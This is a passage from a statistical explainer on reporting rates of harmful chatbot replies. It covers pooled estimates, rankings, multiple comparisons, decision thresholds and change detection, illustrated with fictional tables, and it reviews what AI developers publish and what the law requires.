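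A budget also shows where extra work would help most. With 50,000 turns, the final range for extremism includes the old rate of 0.9 per 100,000, so the team can't say that the rate has risen. The lower end is so low mainly because the four flagged turns may include false positives. Having people read those turns would do more to establish a rise than many thousands more automated labels. If they confirm all four, the lower end rises from 0.1 to about 1.5, above the old rate.

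## Publishing many harm rates: rankings, thresholds and changes over time

People who read a table of harm rates usually count how many categories look bad, pick out the worst and compare the table with the previous one. Each of these uses combines many estimates, and the result can mislead even when each estimate is as good as possible on its own.

### Estimates that are too spread out or too alike

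With $T$ for the variance of the true rates, $V$ for the sampling variance and $w=T/(T+V)$ for the shrinkage weight, as before, the estimates have, on average, the variances

$$\text{Var(direct)}=T+V,\qquad \text{Var(pooled)}=w^2(T+V)=wT.$$

Direct estimates are therefore more spread out than the true rates, and pooled estimates are less spread out. Thomas Louis described the second problem in 1984 and proposed correcting it by moving the pooled estimates away from their mean until their variance matches the estimated variance of the true rates. In this simple model, that means using $\sqrt{w}$ as the weight instead of $w$.

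The problem is slight when all eleven categories are pooled, because the weight $w$ is 0.94. It is easier to see when only the seven rarest are pooled, because $w$ is then 0.60. All rates in the table are per 100,000 turns, and rank 1 is the most common of the seven.

| Category | True rate | Direct estimate | Pooled estimate | Louis's correction | True rank | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
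| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 18 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Sexual minors | 12.3 | 16 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 8 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 8 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Standard deviation | 4.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 | | |

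Only one of these harms, violent wrongdoing, has a true rate above 15 per 100,000. The direct estimates put two other harms above that threshold, and the pooled estimates put none above it. Louis's correction gives the right number, one, but identifies the wrong harm. The correction is meant to get the overall spread right, and it makes the individual estimates somewhat worse than the pooled ones. The total squared error is 120 for the direct estimates, 69 for the pooled estimates and 80 after the correction.

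### Rankings and the highest estimate

The last column of the table comes from the pooled model's probabilities. A category's expected rank is one plus the sum, over the other categories, of the probability that each has a higher rate:

$$\bar R_c=1+\sum_{j\ne c}P(r_j>r_c\mid\text{data}).$$

The expected ranks run only from 1.9 to 6.4 because the data leave the order so uncertain. The model gives an 82% probability that violence is more common than violent wrongdoing, but violence is actually less common.

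Fresh samples would often produce a different order. Self-harm has the lowest true rate, but if the counts are independent, it would have the lowest count, without a tie, in only about 31% of samples of 50,000 turns. The order at the top of the full list is much more stable, and sexual content would have more cases than harassment in about 99% of samples.

Wei Shen and Thomas Louis showed in 1998 that no single set of estimates is best for the individual values, their spread and their ranks at once. They proposed "triple-goal" estimates as a compromise. For seven categories, the procedure has three steps.

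1. Average the seven posterior distributions to estimate how the true rates are spread.
2. Compute the expected ranks and put the categories in that order.
3. Give the lowest category the value one fourteenth of the way up the estimated distribution, the next one the value three fourteenths of the way up, and so on.

A developer that publishes only one column probably shouldn't use these values, since most readers look up individual rates. It could instead publish the pooled estimates and use probabilities to answer questions about how the categories rank.

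The highest direct estimate needs special caution because chance helps determine which category ranks first, so the estimate tends to be too high. If seven harms all had a true rate of 9.5 per 100,000, the highest of their direct estimates would average 15.8. In the fictional sample, violence has the highest direct estimate of the seven rare categories, at 18, but its true rate is 13.7. The bias is small when one category is far ahead of the rest. Sexual content has the highest direct estimate in the full list, at 98, which is below its true rate of 110.2.

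This bias can make a useless intervention look successful. If a team adds a safeguard for whichever rare harm had the highest estimate last month, the next estimate will probably be lower even if the safeguard does nothing. A correct pooled model doesn't have this bias, because its estimates already account for chance, but its prior has to be about right.

### Many comparisons at once

Choosing the highest estimate is one case of the multiple comparisons problem. If a team runs independent tests for change on each of the eleven rates at the usual 5% level, and none has changed, it has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. The classic remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then requires stronger evidence, but the estimates stay the same.

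Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012) that a multilevel model usually makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Pooling moves the estimates toward one another, so fewer differences look large. Gelman, Hill and Yajima also care more about getting the sign or size of a difference badly wrong than about wrongly rejecting the claim that two effects are exactly equal, which is rarely true.

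The amount of protection follows from the shrinkage weight. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two direct estimates with the same sampling variance $V$. Pooling multiplies their difference by $w$ and its standard error by $\sqrt{w}$, so the test statistic becomes

$$z_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{w}\;\frac{y_1-y_2}{\sqrt{2V}}.$$

With a weight of 0.60, two direct estimates must differ by about 2.5 standard errors, rather than the usual 1.96, before the pooled interval for their difference excludes zero. The Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs among seven categories requires about 3.0. With the weight of 0.94 from the full list, the threshold is only 2.02, so pooling provides almost no protection against false positives from multiple comparisons.

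That is reasonable if the rates vary as widely as estimated, because most of the differences between them are then real. But this depends on the model of how the rates vary, and that model fitted extremism badly. A multilevel model also doesn't guarantee a particular false alarm rate for any one harm. Nor can it correct for choices made outside it, such as trying several definitions of extremism and publishing the one with the lowest rate. Registering definitions and comparisons in advance deals with that problem better.

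### Deciding whether a rate is too high

A developer may have set a limit on the rate of a serious harm, say 3 per 100,000 turns, above which it will delay a release or add a safeguard. Calculating the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit is more useful than only comparing the estimate with the limit, because the comparison ignores the estimate's uncertainty.

The table gives this probability for three harms whose true rates are all above 3. The first column of probabilities uses the Jeffreys prior, which does not use the old rates. The second uses the GPT-5.2 rates with the looser prior ($\alpha=1.5$), the third uses the tighter one ($\alpha=4$), and the last allows for occasional large changes.

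| Category | Cases | Own data only | Looser prior | Tighter prior | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 4 | 96% | 29% | 2% | 72% |
| Self-harm | 1 | 39% | 45% | 66% | 65% |
| Mental health | 0 | 8% | 13% | 28% | 27% |

For self-harm, the pooled estimate under the looser prior is 3.1, just above the limit, but the probability that the rate exceeds the limit is below one half. This is because the distribution has a long upper tail, which raises its mean above its median.

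What the developer should do also depends on the costs. Suppose that failing to act on a rate above the limit costs $R$ times as much as acting on a rate below it. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$P(r>3\mid\text{data})>\frac{1}{1+R}.$$

If missing a severe harm is as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability is above 50%. Under the looser prior, it would then act on none of the three harms. If missing a severe harm is nine times as bad, the cut-off drops to 10% and the developer should act on all three, including mental health, for which it has seen no cases.

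The choice of prior can affect the decision more than how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Under the tighter prior, the developer would act on extremism only if a miss were about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Publishing the probability under more than one prior would show how much the decision depends on the prior. It would also let readers apply their own ratio, which is useful because missed harms mostly hurt users, while delayed releases mostly hurt the developer.

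Under this rule, a rate slightly above the limit counts the same as one far above it. If errors instead matter in proportion to their size, and an underestimate is nine times as bad as an equally large overestimate, the best planning figure is the 90th percentile of the distribution. For extremism under the looser prior, that is 4.0 per 100,000, compared with the pooled estimate of 2.5.

### Changes from one model to the next

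The most newsworthy number in a harm report is often a change between two estimates, which has the errors of both. The fivefold rise in extremism between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is based on about two cases in 200,000 conversations and 32 in 700,000. An exact 95% interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 39, which excludes no change, but it would not after a Bonferroni correction for eleven categories. The evidence of a rise is much stronger for hate, which rose by a factor of 2.2, with an interval of 1.5 to 3.1.

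Even a real change in a harm rate may have nothing to do with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with how much rates changed between adjacent models. For the median category, rates varied more within a deployment. Above the 75th percentile of categories, they changed more between models, so the largest changes tended to coincide with a new model.

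This finding is hard to interpret. OpenAI updated its system prompts during the deployments, so some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the product. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5.2 data cover a little over seven weeks, with about 27,000 conversations a week. A harm with a rate of 17.9 per 100,000 would appear only about five times a week, and counts that low can easily double or halve by chance.

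A comparison between models should still allow for real weekly variation. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of cases, $W_1$ and $W_2$ the numbers of weeks, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the weekly log rate, the variance of the log ratio is roughly

$$\frac1{K_1}+\frac1{K_2}+\tau^2\left(\frac1{W_1}+\frac1{W_2}\right).$$

If $\tau$ were 0.3, the interval for the rise in hate would widen from 1.5–3.1 to 1.2–3.9. Labelling more turns from the same weeks would not shrink the last term. The GPT-5.4 data cover only two weeks, so extending the window would help more.

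Clerical errors can also make a rate appear to change. In their registered analysis plan, Williams and colleagues entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The GPT-5.4 rate was 322.3, so the mistake would have made a 20% rise look more than fourfold. They found the error after seeing the results and corrected it, although the wrong figure had favoured their method. Publishing counts and sample sizes beside rates makes such mistakes easier to catch.

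### Detectable changes and false alerts

Pinterest decides in advance how large a change it needs to notice. Dobi and colleagues define the minimum detectable effect as the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. They compare two seven-day averages. If $h$ is the half-width of the 95% interval for one day and $\theta_0$ the usual prevalence, the smallest detectable relative change is about

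$$0.76\,\frac{h}{\theta_0}.$$

Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5.0%, 6.0% and 6.5% in three policy areas, using 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. Uniform samples of chatbot traffic would be far less sensitive. With 50,000 correctly labelled turns a day, a developer could detect a change of about 20% in the rate of sexual content, but the self-harm rate would have to rise by about 110% to be reliably detected. Matching Pinterest's 6.5% for self-harm would take about 14 million labelled turns a day, unless the developer could use risk scores to direct the sampling, as Pinterest does.

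The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, but changes in the mix of topics and in how the judge interprets the policy can last for days. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a best case and check it against past data. If the correlation between estimates one day apart were 0.5 and halved with each further day, the smallest detectable change would be 56% larger than the formula gives.

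When a weekly change exceeds the threshold, Pinterest's system alerts an on-call employee. Before accepting the change as real, the team relabels the same items and has experts review the violations that most influence the estimate. If the judge is found to be biased, the team corrects the affected days retrospectively. These checks are worth copying because daily changes in Pinterest's estimates often come more from labelling quality and topic mix than from sampling error.

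Pinterest is especially suspicious of sudden rises, since false positives push low rates upward. That is sensible, but a team should apply the same checks to large falls, because checking only rises would bias the series. If a judge suddenly began missing half of all cases, the measured rate would fall, and a team that checked only rises would not investigate.

Alerts also have a multiple comparisons problem. Testing eleven categories every week at the 5% level would produce about 29 false alarms a year even if nothing changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts. A stricter level for ordinary harms would reduce the number of false alarms. The most severe harms could have a looser level, because missing a real increase in them is worse.

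### What AI developers publish

Only a few publications give rates for actual use. The most detailed are by Williams and colleagues, who count final assistant turns in filtered ChatGPT traffic, and Sharma and colleagues, who count Claude conversations. Both give sample sizes, and Sharma and colleagues also give a 95% interval for at least one rate. Williams and colleagues' charts have error bars of one standard error, which contain the true rate only about 68% of the time even under ideal conditions.

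In its October 2025 figures on distress, OpenAI gave shares of weekly users and of messages without uncertainty intervals. It warned that the estimates "may change materially" and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It also reported that undesired replies had become 65% to 80% less common in recent traffic, depending on the topic, but not how common they had been, so readers can't tell from the reduction alone how many remain.

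News coverage can easily get the units of such figures wrong. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology news site heise, reported the 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning as 0.15% of conversations. Platformer, a technology newsletter, kept the correct unit and multiplied 0.07% by 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania. But 0.07% has only one significant digit, so rounding alone allows anything from 520,000 to 600,000. Adding the figures for the three kinds of distress would count some people twice, because OpenAI says the groups overlap.

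Most other published numbers measure enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation material for January to June 2026. Such counts can rise because harm has increased, detection has improved or the service has grown. They need no sampling interval, but they leave out everything the company failed to detect.

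OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't give a figure for any earlier quarter or say how many users or conversations the total involved. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and is meant to cover the second half of 2026. The company says it will include "relevant data" on violence and other safety issues but hasn't listed the metrics, so it is unclear whether the reports will contain any rates.

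Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) instead describes individual operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they "aren't typical misuse". These cases are good evidence of what attackers can do with Claude, but nobody can derive a rate from them. The same is true of Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse, which are not a random sample of users or even of offenders.

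The largest published percentage, and the hardest to interpret, comes from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. A US company submits this document before selling shares to the public. In *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, van Ess (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026. He calculates that this was at least $814 million.

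The 5% to 7% figure is a share of revenue, so it does not mean that 5,000 to 7,000 of every 100,000 turns were harmful. A customer can break commercial terms without receiving a harmful reply, and a customer who breaks them may also do plenty of permitted work. The true share from rule-breaking customers could be higher, because the figure covers only customers whom Anthropic identified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

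Social media companies have published prevalence figures for longer than AI developers have. YouTube estimated that rule-breaking videos received 0.16% to 0.18% of views in late 2020. Pinterest keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential. Facebook's first figure for hate speech, covering the third quarter of 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views. For rarer violations such as terrorism, Facebook has given only an upper limit, for example 0.05% of views. AI developers could easily do the same, and publishing an upper limit is more honest than publishing a precise figure based on two or three cases.

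### What the law requires

None of the main European or American laws on these services requires a developer to publish how often its model gives harmful replies.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest. It requires online services to publish regular reports on content moderation, including the numbers of complaints and moderation decisions, and indicators of the error rate of automated tools. The largest platforms and search engines must also assess the severity and probability of systemic risks. Dobi and colleagues write that such transparency rules increasingly create an expectation of exposure-based measurement, but the act doesn't require a prevalence estimate. OpenAI already reports under the act, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers January to December 2025.

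The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline. Both state laws focus on catastrophic risks, so they don't cover most of the eleven categories. Another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which is also a count.

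A single incident can justify an urgent response even when the rate of such incidents is unknown. But if reported incidents double in a year, a regulator can't tell whether the service has become more dangerous without knowing how much it was used and having a detection method that stayed the same.

### Precedents in official statistics

Governments already use partially pooled estimates to make important decisions. The US Census Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates programme uses a Fay-Herriot model on a log scale to combine each county's survey results with a regression on tax returns, food assistance and other records. The Department of Education uses the programme's estimates of the number of poor children in each school district to distribute money under Title I, the main federal grant for schools in poor areas.

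Before Congress let funding depend on the model, it asked for a review by a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The panel compared the model's county estimates with results from the 1990 census. An AI developer has no census to compare against, but it could let outside statisticians examine its statistical model and relabel a random sample. The Census Bureau also publishes 90% intervals for its county estimates, so users can see which ones are imprecise.

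For rare harms, rules for marking or withholding unreliable figures have to use the interval's width relative to the estimate, or the number of cases. The US National Center for Health Statistics normally prints a percentage if its sample is large enough and its interval is no wider than five percentage points. The interval for self-harm, from 0.05 to 11.1 per 100,000, would pass easily because it is only about 0.01 percentage points wide, but that width is more than five times the estimate.

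Mortality statistics provide a better model. The US government's WONDER database labels a death rate unreliable when it is based on fewer than 20 deaths. In the eleven-category example, only sexual content and harassment would avoid this label. Emotional reliance, with 19 cases, would fall one short of the threshold. WONDER also withholds some counts below ten to protect privacy, but a safety report should still publish small counts of severe harms, with the rates marked unreliable and their intervals shown, so that readers are warned of these harms.

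### A filled-in reporting table

A developer could publish the fictional sample in the form below. The sample covers GPT-5.4 traffic from 12 to 26 March 2026, and all rates are per 100,000 turns. The example assumes the labels are correct. A real report would also give the judge's false positive rate and sensitivity for each category.

| | Sexual content | Extremism | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
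| Cases in 50,000 random turns | 49 | 4 (unreliable) | 0 (unreliable) |
| Direct estimate | 98 | 8 | 0 |
| Exact 95% interval | 73 to 130 | 2.2 to 20.5 | 0 to 7.4 |
| Pooled estimate | 97.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Pooled 95% interval | 73 to 126 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 0.1 to 5.0 |
| Pooling model | Gamma prior, shape 1.5, centred on the GPT-5.2 rate of 88.7 | Same, centred on 0.9 | Same, centred on 3.5 |
| Weight on the category's own data | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
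| Pooled estimate with a heavier-tailed prior | 97.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Traffic left out | API, Enterprise, Codex, employees, Temporary Chats, users who opted out, chats with files | Same | Same |

The choice of method hardly matters for sexual content. For extremism, the pooled estimate more than doubles when the prior allows for large changes, so a reader should rely mainly on the exact interval. The pooled interval for mental health has an upper limit of 5.0, just below the true rate of 5.2, which the exact interval contains.
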